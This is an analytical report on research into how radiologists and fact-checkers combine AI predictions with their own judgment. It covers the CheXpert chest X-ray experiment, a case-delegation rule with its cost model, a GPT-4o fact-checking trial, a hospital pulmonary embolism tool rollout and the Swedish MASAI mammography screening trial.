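# Nikhil Agarwal's case for delegating cases between AI and radiologists instead of giving AI advice on every case

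## What happened when radiologists were given AI predictions?

Nikhil Agarwal, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran an experiment on how radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, use predictions from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. He ran it with Alex Moehring of the Wharton School, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School and Tobias Salz, also an economist at MIT. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and that few should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, unless radiologists learn to use the predictions better.

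That conflicts with the usual plan for AI in medicine, which is to give the doctor a second opinion and leave the doctor in charge. This report calls that plan blanket assistance, meaning that the doctor sees the AI prediction (the probability the AI gives that a finding is present) on every case. The plan is appealing because radiologists can catch the AI's mistakes and have contextual information about the patient that the AI lacks. In theory, a radiologist who weighs the prediction correctly should also do at least as well on average as without it.

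The alternative is delegation, in which a rule uses the AI prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a human alone, or a human who sees the prediction (an assisted reading). Delegation usually involves selective automation, in which the AI decides some cases with no human reading and humans decide the rest. Whether delegation works better than giving radiologists AI predictions on every case depends on how they use those predictions.

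### The experiment

The team recruited 227 professional radiologists. Most came through teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff of VinMec, a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% had worked with AI tools before. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It uses only the image and outputs a probability for each of fourteen findings.

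Radiologists read cases under four conditions, with or without the AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The history provides contextual information that CheXpert does not have. For example, a cloudy patch on the film could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points towards pneumonia, and without one cancer becomes more likely.

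For each finding, radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they saw figures on the AI's past performance and fifty example X-rays with its outputs, and they had to answer a set of comprehension questions correctly. Unfamiliarity with the tool is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

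The team combined three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, fifteen under each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, the VinMec radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. In the third, another 35 radiologists read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) released the readings publicly in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, so outsiders can check the analysis.

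Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct diagnoses, but most chest findings have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. Where a test does exist, doctors order it mainly for patients whose scans already looked suspicious, so medical records contain little information about the people a radiologist wrongly cleared. The team therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. It averaged their probabilities and counted a finding as present when the average exceeded 50%. This pooled judgment is the diagnostic standard, and "accuracy" below means agreement with it.

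When participants had the patient's history but not the AI prediction, they disagreed with the diagnostic standard on about 19% of judgments. The radiologists who had originally read these films at Stanford disagreed with it at the same rate, which suggests that participants didn't take less care because no patient was waiting.

### What the predictions did to accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues concentrate on two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung clouded by something other than air) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something wrong with the heart or the structures around it in the middle of the chest). They compare readers by AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader assigns a higher probability of the finding to a randomly chosen patient who has it than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect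 ranking.

The AI scored 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI prediction with a radiologist's own unassisted report would score 0.88 and be more accurate than 86% of them. Combining the two could therefore improve on the AI alone, but only slightly.

The finding that the AI outperformed 78% of radiologists depends heavily on whose consensus counts as correct. The standard was a panel of five specialists at one hospital, Mount Sinai. If the participants' pooled readings replace that panel, the AI falls to the 43rd or 48th percentile of radiologists, depending on whether those readings were made with or without the clinical history. This alternative has its own bias, since it rewards habits the participants share. The original draft of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), which drew on 180 radiologists, reported that the AI outperformed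 almost two-thirds of them.

When radiologists saw the AI's prediction, their reported probabilities were 18.3% closer to the AI's, and they took slightly longer per case.

However, seeing the AI prediction did not measurably change radiologists' average accuracy. Without the AI prediction or clinical history, the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the diagnostic standard was 0.226. Showing the AI prediction increased that distance by 0.003, which is slightly worse, with a standard error of 0.004. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out an average improvement of more than about 2%. Clinical history reduced the distance by 4.0%. This effect is modest, but it means radiologists have useful information that CheXpert lacks, which is one reason to keep them involved.

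*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), an outside check, compared the readings of all 227 radiologists with the panel's on fifteen findings. On average, a reading fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it. This small gain is hard to interpret because, on thirteen of the fifteen findings taken together, the panel marked only 4.3% of cases as positive, so a reader who called everything absent would have agreed with it more than 95% of the time. On those thirteen findings, the effect of the AI on the distance measure was +0.001, again indistinguishable from zero. The public registration of the repeated-reading design, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2022), had listed pooled outcomes of this sort as primary, so the lack of a detectable effect is not a product of picking two convenient findings afterwards.

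The average effect was flat, but AI predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent (a prediction below 20%), seeing the prediction brought radiologists closer to the diagnostic standard. When the AI was uncertain, with predictions in the middle of the range, radiologists' readings and follow-up decisions were worse with assistance than without it. Assistance also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident, for the most part correctly, that nothing was there. Predictions above 80% were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

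*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined the same weakness in 140 of the participants. Assistance helped less the further a prediction was from the panel's judgment of the truth. Inaccurate predictions made readings worse when all fifteen findings were pooled, and on half of the findings individually. The data come from the same experiment, so the paper adds detail more than independent confirmation.

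### Two errors in weighing the evidence

A radiologist who gave an uncertain AI prediction the weight it deserved would lose nothing by seeing it. Since showing radiologists these predictions did harm over a whole range, they must be making a mistake when they combine the predictions with their own views. Agarwal and colleagues tried to identify the mistake.

They used a model from the economist David Grether, who developed it to study how people revise probabilities. It works in odds: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence multiplies odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

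**log-odds with the AI = *b* × (the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds without the AI)**

"The AI's evidence" is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely this prediction is when the finding is present and how likely it is when the finding is absent. For a perfect reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the ratio is calculated given everything the reasoner has already seen.

Radiologists can depart from this by using the wrong weights. Automation neglect means giving the AI prediction too little weight relative to one's own judgment (*b* smaller than *d*), and automation bias means giving it too much (*b* larger than *d*). Radiologists can also get the evidence term itself wrong. Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI prediction as separate evidence when it is partly based on what the radiologist has already seen. This mistake is easy to make here because CheXpert's prediction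 and the radiologist's judgment are based on the same X-ray.

To estimate the weights, the team used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI, and trained a statistical model to estimate the correct probability given both sources. It then compared three versions of the equation. The version in which radiologists treat the AI prediction as independent of their own reading fitted far better than the other two, with a misfit statistic of 3.25 against 32.22 and 29.27. In that version, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88. An AI prediction that should multiply the odds by ten on its own would therefore multiply them by only about 1.8.

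A hypothetical case illustrates the errors. Suppose one patient in ten has an airspace opacity, and missing one is twice as bad as a false alarm, so follow-up makes sense when the probability is above 33%. A radiologist sees a faint shadow at the base of a lung, suspects it is only overlapping tissue, puts the probability of an opacity at 30%, and decides against follow-up. CheXpert's prediction, based on the same shadow, is 40%.

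The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so a prediction of 40% should be compared with CheXpert's predictions for other patients who have a similar shadow. Suppose that CheXpert usually gives those patients a much higher number when the opacity is real. Then 40% is mildly reassuring, and the odds should halve. Comparing it with the base rate of 10% would instead multiply the odds by six. The table sets *d* to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

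| How the radiologist treats the AI's 40% | Odds of an opacity | Probability | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees it | 0.43 | 30% | No |
| Weighs it correctly | 0.43 × ½ = 0.21 | 18% | No |
| Automation neglect only (*b* = 0.26) | 0.43 × ½^0.26 = 0.36 | 26% | No |
| Automation neglect and signal dependence neglect | 0.43 × 6^0.26 = 0.68 | 41% | Yes |

With automation neglect alone, the radiologist adjusts in the right direction but too little. If this small adjustment is enough to cross the threshold for follow-up, the full adjustment would have crossed it too, so a perfect reasoner would also have changed every decision that the radiologist changes. The radiologist misses some good changes, but AI assistance does not make decisions worse on average. (The proof requires *d* to be exactly 1, so the result holds only approximately at the estimated 0.88.) Automation bias can make assistance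 harmful, because an adjustment that is too large can cross a threshold that the correct one would not have reached.

Signal dependence neglect can make a radiologist adjust the probability in the wrong direction. In the last row, the radiologist counts the shadow twice, reads a reassuring number as an alarming one, and orders a follow-up that the evidence does not support. Automation neglect makes the error smaller, because the same mistake with full weight on the AI's prediction would have raised the probability to 72%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any positive weights, a person who neglects signal dependence does worse with the AI than without it in some cases. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not fix the problem, and would make it worse in a case like this one.

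The team estimates that ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the experiment's readings. In those readings, assistance increased the distance from the diagnostic standard by 0.042, where a perfect reasoner would have reduced it by 0.085. A model with automation neglect but no signal dependence neglect also wrongly predicts an improvement there, of 0.060. In another 25.1% of readings, ignoring the overlap still moved radiologists in the right direction and no further than was correct, and assistance reduced the distance by 0.095. In the remaining half, where radiologists could overshoot, assistance increased it by 0.032. Weighted by size, the effects in the three groups almost cancel, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

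The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The probabilities radiologists set on the slider do not match how often findings are actually present. When the team corrected the unassisted reports for this, the estimated weights became 0.60 on the AI's evidence and 0.64 on the radiologist's own, which are too close to suggest much neglect of the AI in particular. The version of the model that ignores overlap still fitted much better than the others, although all three fitted worse than before. The team had not preregistered this part of the analysis, so the exact weights deserve some caution. The case for delegation does not depend on those weights, because Agarwal and colleagues derived their rule directly from the performance of the AI, the unassisted radiologists and the assisted radiologists.

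## How does the delegation rule decide who reads a case, and what does time cost?

To build the delegation rule, Agarwal and colleagues work out what the AI alone, an unassisted radiologist and an assisted radiologist would each be expected to cost at each value of the AI prediction, and choose the cheapest. The cost of an option is

***m* × *V* + *C***

*V* is the expected decision loss, which counts wrong decisions in units of one missed finding (a false negative). Multiplying *V* by *m*, the dollar cost of a missed finding, converts the loss into money. *C* is the cost of human time. The team set it at $10 for any case a radiologist reads, roughly what it paid per patient, and at zero when the AI decides alone.

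### Putting a number on wrong decisions

To add up misses and false alarms, the team had to weigh one against the other, and it inferred the weights from the radiologists' own choices. A radiologist who recommends follow-up at a 40% probability of disease but not at 25% must think a miss is worse than a false alarm. How much worse depends on the probability at which the recommendation changes. In the median estimate, a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, which corresponds to recommending follow-up above about 33%.

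The estimates vary widely around the median. For a radiologist at the lower quartile, a false alarm counts as 0.27 of a miss, so they would order follow-up when the probability of disease is above 21%. At the upper quartile, a false alarm counts as 1.26 misses and the threshold is 56%. The mean is 1.16, so an analyst who used it instead of the median would treat a false alarm as slightly worse than a miss. The participants also don't usually make this decision, since a radiologist normally reports what the film shows and another doctor chooses the treatment.

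With the exchange rate fixed, the team compared every decision with the diagnostic standard. For each patient, it averaged the loss across the radiologists who had read the case with the AI prediction, and separately across those who had read it without. It then fitted a smooth curve to each set of averages, giving the expected loss of each option at each AI prediction. The curve for assisted reading comes from radiologists who saw the prediction, so it already includes the harm from their two errors in weighing it.

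### A worked example

In an invented example, the AI gives each of 100 patients a 40% probability of having an airspace opacity, and 40 of them have one. Because 40% is above the 33% threshold, the AI alone would order follow-up for all 100. It would miss no opacities and raise 60 false alarms, each counting half as much as a miss, for a loss of 30. An unassisted radiologist misses 8 opacities and raises 28 false alarms, for a loss of 22. A radiologist who sees the AI's prediction also misses 8 but raises 36 false alarms, for a loss of 26.

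Hiring the unassisted radiologist therefore avoids 8 units of loss per 100 cases, or 0.08 per case. If a missed finding costs $100, that is worth $8 per case, less than the $10 fee, so the AI should decide. If a missed finding costs $1,000, it is worth $80, so the radiologist should read the case. The break-even point is a cost of $125 per missed finding. In general, a human is worth paying for only when *m*, the cost of a missed finding, times the loss avoided per case exceeds $10. At *m* = $100, the human has to avert more than a tenth of a missed finding per case.

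The table adds two more groups of invented patients.

| AI prediction | Loss per 100 cases: AI alone | Unassisted radiologist | Assisted radiologist | Cheapest at *m* = $100 | Cheapest at *m* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 8 | 6 | AI alone | AI alone |
| 40% | 30 | 22 | 26 | AI alone | Unassisted radiologist |
| 70% | 15 | 13 | 11 | AI alone | Assisted radiologist |

In the 5% group, the AI prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does even better. The experiment showed the same pattern for predictions below 20%, where the AI alone was closer to the diagnostic standard than assisted radiologists were.

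The choice between assisted and unassisted reading is simpler than the choice between human and AI. Assisted reading is cheaper when *m* × *V*(assisted) + $10 is less than *m* × *V*(unassisted) + $10. The $10 and *m* cancel, leaving only the two losses to compare. As long as both kinds of reading take the same time, radiologists should see the prediction if it improves their decisions and not otherwise, regardless of what a miss costs or what radiologists earn.

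### Results for airspace opacity

Nobody knows the true value of *m*, so Agarwal and colleagues solved the problem for values from $1 to $100,000. Below $100, the AI decides almost every case, because even at $100 a radiologist has to avoid 10 units of loss per 100 cases to be worth the fee, and the average loss of an unassisted radiologist is only about 12.4.

A missed pneumonia presumably costs far more than $100, so the results at higher values of *m* matter more. As *m* rises, the rule assigns more cases to humans, up to a maximum of 51%. Most of those cases go to a radiologist who does not see the AI prediction.

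At that point the cost of a miss is so large that $10 hardly matters. The AI still decides the other 49% of cases because, at those predictions, involving a radiologist would make decisions worse on average, with or without AI assistance. Automating these cases therefore saves money without reducing accuracy, at least if the panel's judgment is the right measure of accuracy.

The team also plotted average human time against decision loss. When the AI decides every case, human time is zero. Using more radiologist time lowers the loss until 51% of cases go to radiologists, after which more human reading would add both time and errors. Having an unassisted radiologist read every case takes 2.8 minutes per patient and gives a loss of 12.4 per 100 cases, equivalent to about 12 misses, 25 false alarms, or some mixture. The loss-minimising rule has a lower loss and saves $4.90 per case, which is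 the automated share (49%) of the $10 fee. The gains over giving radiologists AI advice on every case are similar.

The results for the other main finding, cardiomediastinal abnormality, are broadly similar. In their 2023 draft, Agarwal and colleagues put human involvement at about 50% for airspace opacity and no more than 10% for cardiomediastinal abnormality, even when errors were weighted very heavily. That draft treated a miss as equal to three false alarms instead of two. The similar figure for airspace opacity is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the exact ratio, but it is of little help in predicting the result for radiologists who consider false alarms worse than misses.

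### What a better reader would change

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the exercise with an ideal Bayesian reader, who makes neither of the radiologists' two errors. Unlike the main result, this comparison depends on a model, because the ideal reader is a statistical construction.

Seeing the prediction never makes the ideal reader's decisions worse, so assisted reading becomes common once a miss costs more than $100. When a miss costs $10,000, the AI alone decides only 21% of cases, those where spending $10 on the ideal reader would not change the decision. The other 79% go to assisted reading.

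So if radiologists learned to use the predictions properly, the rule would give them more work. The size of the increase is uncertain because the estimate has changed a lot between versions. In the 2023 draft, the ideal reader was involved in no more than half of airspace opacity cases at the same $10,000.

The results for the ideal reader also suggest an option that the rule leaves out. A radiologist could report a probability without seeing the AI prediction, and a computer could then combine the two numbers. Radiologists would not need training to correct their errors in combining them, because the computer would do it. If they reported honestly, the results for the ideal reader would be a fair guide to how well this would work. But radiologists who know that a computer will adjust their answer might distort it, for example by exaggerating a suspicion so that the adjustment doesn't remove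 it. Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem to future work. This option seems to me the most important omission, since it could keep most of the value of radiologists' information without relying on them to combine it correctly with the AI prediction.

### An independent reanalysis

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, built a routing rule using data from the same experiment. They used the 159 radiologists who never saw a patient twice, trained the rule on 259 X-rays and tested it on the other 65. Their rule chooses between the same three options but uses the X-ray image as well as the AI prediction. They also score the distance between the reported probability and the diagnostic standard, whereas Agarwal and colleagues score decisions.

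The rule again sends fewer cases to humans as the charge for their time rises. For airspace opacity, it sends 94% of test cases to a human when there is no charge, 54% when the charge per reading is 0.02 on the probability scale, 8% at 0.05 and none at 0.10. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the share is 79% with no charge and below 2% at the smallest charge. Sending 79% of those cases to humans did not improve the score, which was also 0.768 with the AI alone. For airspace opacity, humans raised the score from 0.697 to 0.795.

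The 94% and the 51% ceiling appear to conflict because the two measures treat the AI differently. If a finding is absent and the AI gives it a 30% probability, the distance measure records an error of 0.30, while a decision rule with a 33% threshold records none. Hedged predictions therefore make the AI look worse in this reanalysis.

When human time was assigned no cost, the best single policy was giving radiologists AI assistance on every case, and routing beat it by about 0.025 on both findings. That supports choosing the reader case by case. It doesn't show that assisted reading should be rare, because the reported shares of cases read by humans combine assisted and unassisted readings. The sample is also small, since 8% of the 65 test X-rays is only five patients.

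### How the time argument changed

AI assistance slowed radiologists down slightly in the experiment, so it did not offer the time savings that could have justified it without a gain in accuracy. The 2023 draft reported an extra 6.75 seconds per case on a baseline of 158, or about 4%. At the draft's rate of $4 a minute for radiologists' time, that is 45 cents per case.

The draft described those extra seconds as a non-trivial increase and counted them against assisted reading when working out who should read each case. It listed the added time and radiologists' misuse of the predictions as reasons to prefer delegation. For the ideal reader, saving time was the only reason the draft found for withholding a prediction.

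In the 2026 revision, AI advice adds 5.9 seconds to a reading time of 154 seconds, still about 4%, but Agarwal and colleagues now treat reading times with and without AI as equal. In their conclusion, they blame only misuse of the predictions for the problems with AI advice. Delegation saves time only through the cases that no human reads.

The revision is more convincing on this point. At $3.60 a minute, the extra 5.9 seconds that assisted reading takes per case cost about 35 cents. If a miss costs $1,000, assisted reading would recover that cost by preventing one extra miss in about 2,800 cases. The time cost could decide between assisted and unassisted reading if they were otherwise equal, but it is too small to justify automating half the work on its own.

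The slowdown is also less certain after controlling for session and case order. The estimate for the first design is then 4.5 seconds with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. Practice had a much larger effect. Among radiologists who read the same patients in four sessions, reading times fell by about 80 seconds between the first session and the last. The team left the third design out of its timing estimates because radiologists in that design always saw the AI prediction on their second look at a case, when they would have been faster anyway.

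As a check, the team replaced the flat $10 with the measured time for each kind of reading at each AI prediction, priced at $3.60 a minute. The results were much the same for both findings.

The $10 fee deserves more scrutiny than the 36 cents. Participants had to enter probabilities for a long list of findings, and took 2.8 minutes per patient. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* reports an average of under 15 seconds across 18,680 chest X-rays from daily practice. The rule depends only on the ratio of *m* to the fee, so a $1 fee would divide every threshold by ten. The AI would then decide almost everything only when a miss cost less than $10, and the saving at the loss-minimising point would be 49 cents instead of $4.90. The 51% ceiling would stay the same because it depends only on accuracy.

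### Limits of the simulation

Agarwal and colleagues applied the delegation rule to readings they had already collected, so no radiologist in this experiment worked under it. A follow-up experiment later tested such rules on people. Choosing the best reader for each prediction and measuring the gain on the same 324 patients can overstate a rule's benefit, because some of the apparent differences between readers are due to chance. For the 2023 draft, the researchers set aside a quarter of the cases for testing. In the revision, they guard against this problem by averaging within patients and cross-validating the smoothness of the curves, but they give no margin of error for the 51%.

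The rule also handles one finding at a time, which can greatly reduce the saving because a hospital saves the fee only if no human reads the film at all. If the AI could safely decide 49% of cases for one finding and 49% for another, and the two were unrelated, only 24% of films would need no radiologist. CheXpert makes predictions for fourteen findings, so the share could be smaller still. Agarwal and colleagues say their approach best suits cases where the treating doctor has a particular finding in mind, which is not true of many chest X-rays.

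Too few predictions are above 80% to determine who should read the cases in which the AI is most confident that something is wrong. The evidence for automation is strongest for cases in which the AI is confident that nothing is wrong.

The rule also averages over radiologists. On the two main findings, 48% of them did better on average with AI assistance than without it, although some of the variation between radiologists must be chance. A hospital that could reliably identify those who benefit might reasonably show them more AI predictions than this rule does.

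Finally, the simulation assumes that radiologists would read a delegated case as they did in the experiment, where easy and hard cases were mixed together. Under the rule, they would mostly receive cases on which the AI was uncertain. They might take more care with these cases, or grow tired and slow down. A radiologist who receives a film without a prediction could also guess that the AI was unsure, and so learn something about the prediction without seeing it.

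## Has the argument held up in later experiments and in hospitals?

The delegation rule for chest X-rays was only simulated. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested such a rule on people who judged whether statements were true or false, a simpler task that untrained people can do online. The August 2026 revision also estimates what a much better AI would change.

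### The fact-checking experiment

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims based on Wikipedia pages, about 65% of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without internet access, predicted the probability that each statement was true. The team calibrated these predictions so that about 70% of statements with a prediction of 0.7 were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

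In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI prediction in view. From their answers the team estimated *V*(*x*), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI prediction *x*. (In the X-ray rule, *V* stood for a loss. Here it measures accuracy, so higher is better.)

The benchmark for *V*(*x*) is the accuracy of the AI alone, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. If the prediction *x* is 0.81, the AI classifies the statement as true and is right 81% of the time. If *x* is 0.24, it classifies the statement as false and is right 76% of the time.

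Anyone who sees the AI's prediction could copy it, so a person who used it properly would never be less accurate than the AI alone, but the participants often were. At a prediction of 0.24, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI alone, and at 0.81 they were right 79% of the time, compared with 81%. They did better than the AI at 0.57, where they were right 64% of the time, compared with 57%. The AI should decide wherever *V*(*x*), the accuracy of people shown the prediction *x*, is below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the accuracy of the AI alone. In this experiment, that meant predictions below 0.33 or above 0.69.

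The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which other cases the AI has already taken. If so, *V*(*x*) can be used to predict the accuracy of untested rules. The second stage tested those predictions on about 2,000 new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies.

| Policy | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
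|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without individual predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

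Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people its prediction on every case, and cut human time by more than half. Showing people the predictions on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The best policy beat the AI alone (73.3%) by 1.6 points, almost entirely because people used their own judgment on cases where the AI was unsure.

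The result was different when people had to decide every case. Showing them the predictions then raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, and a coarse signal, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true", worked as well as the exact number. So the experiment supports giving AI advice on every case as the second-best policy, for places where law or custom requires a human decision.

The forecasts were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without predictions. They did better than forecast, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too.

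The experiment also helps assess an option that the X-ray rule left out, in which a computer combines a person's reported probability with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that an ideal combination would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best policy they tested, so this option could improve accuracy in fact-checking by almost nothing. I would not assume the same for radiology, where the ideal reader did noticeably better than real ones on uncertain cases.

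### Two differences from the radiologists

Both groups responded too little to the AI, but apparently for different reasons. The fact-checkers were overconfident in their own judgment, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The team applied the equation it had used for the radiologists, in which a perfect reasoner gives each source a weight of 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6, while the radiologists gave the AI's evidence only 0.26 and their own slightly less than 1. Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

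Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. That is plausible, but the two groups may differ less than this suggests, because the radiologists' neglect of the AI mostly disappeared once the earlier analysis corrected for how they used the probability scale.

The second difference matters more for delegation. Uncertain predictions made radiologists' decisions worse but did no comparable harm to fact-checkers' decisions, probably because the fact-checkers' information overlapped little with the AI's. The correlation between people's unassisted judgments and the AI's was only 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones, so treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence was nearly correct. A radiologist who does the same with CheXpert counts evidence from the same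 X-ray twice. If this explanation is right, the case for automating confident predictions applies to many tasks, while the case for hiding uncertain ones applies mainly where the human and the AI look at the same evidence.

### What a better AI would change

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. For the 2026 revision, the team replaced GPT-4o's predictions on 5,000 of the statements with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of those statements correctly.

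With Sol, the best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But it would beat full automation by only 0.4 points, down from 2.3, because people are barely better than the AI on most of those statements. Giving people AI advice on every statement was 0.8 points more accurate than the AI alone with GPT-4o, but it would be 3.4 points less accurate with Sol, because people would keep overruling an AI that is usually right.

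No participant saw Sol's predictions, so these figures assume that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. They might defer more to a model with a better reputation. The accuracy figure is also probably too low, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors, they judged the database's label wrong or ambiguous in 12.

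### A hospital rollout

Neither experiment involved patients awaiting a diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied an AI tool in ordinary use at a large American academic health system. The tool checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When it finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an alert with the suspicious region highlighted. The health system introduced the tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and the data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, from before and after its introduction.

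Radiologists here received AI advice on every case. In the first year they rejected about 30% of the AI's positive flags. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found nothing, they agreed about 97% of the time throughout.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or that automation bias grew. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the question open, and their data cannot settle it because nobody independently checked who was right. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so accepting another 18% of the flags adds about two diagnoses per 100 scans. Depending on whether the AI was right, these patients either had clots that would otherwise have gone untreated or are taking blood thinners unnecessarily. The overall rate of diagnosis showed no clear change, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month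 to month, enough to hide an effect of this size.

Follow-up scans offer a little evidence that radiologists were right more often than not when they rejected the AI's flag. Among the 26 patients who had another scan within 30 days of a rejection, the AI and the radiologist both saw no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases, and both saw one in 31%. But the sample is small, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

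The productivity figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. The average number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis held roughly steady, at 3.6 hours before the rollout and 3.7 after. But that time includes all the waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long a radiologist spends on a scan. Doctors were also ordering far more scans, up from at most about 900 a month before the rollout to between 1,200 and 1,600 during much of it, and fewer radiologists were signing the reports. Rising demand and staffing changes could explain the higher volume even if the AI didn't help. Death rates were roughly unchanged, which is reassuring, but they are too blunt a measure to detect a modest change in accuracy.

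In 1.6% of all scans in the rollout, radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. These were about 15% of all the clots they diagnosed. If the hospitals had let the AI decide every negative case alone, they would have lost these diagnoses, though some were probably mistakes. The hospitals could not have automated only the negatives most likely to be correct, because that kind of delegation needs a graded prediction and the tool gives only a yes or a no.

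### The Swedish mammography trial

The best clinical evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

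The AI also helped the readers. They could see the risk score, and the software could mark suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. Readers were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading, and to call back any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 29% more per woman screened. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and false positives did not rise significantly.

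Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a mammogram was judged clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI screening was no worse, but it does not establish that it was better. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

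MASAI supports part of the case for delegation. It showed that AI predictions can direct radiologists' limited time to the cases that need it, greatly reducing their workload with no measured loss of accuracy. Cancer registries and biopsies are also a more reliable standard than a panel's opinion. But a human read every mammogram, so the trial did not test selective automation.

The trial also counts against rejecting AI assistance altogether. Removing a second reader would not uncover more cancers, so the gain must have come from something the AI gave the readers, whether the scores, the marks or the instruction to call back the riskiest cases. The trial introduced all of these at once, so it cannot separate their effects. One possible reason for the better result is that radiologists can check a marked spot, whereas a bare probability such as CheXpert's gives them nothing to check. Another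 is that readers formed their own view before seeing the marks.

### Could training or selection rescue assistance?

Agarwal's conclusion makes an exception for radiologists who learn to use the predictions better. In the fact-checking study, participants saw the right answer after every statement, but their use of the AI barely improved. However, they judged only a few dozen statements, and nobody taught them about the errors they were making. The hospital rollout shows that professionals' behaviour can change substantially over two years, though not that it improves, so a delegation rule based on how radiologists respond to a new tool may soon be out of date.

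The alternative is to give AI predictions only to the radiologists who benefit from them. Almost half of those in the X-ray experiment did better with AI, but it is difficult to identify them. In 2024, Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who benefited.

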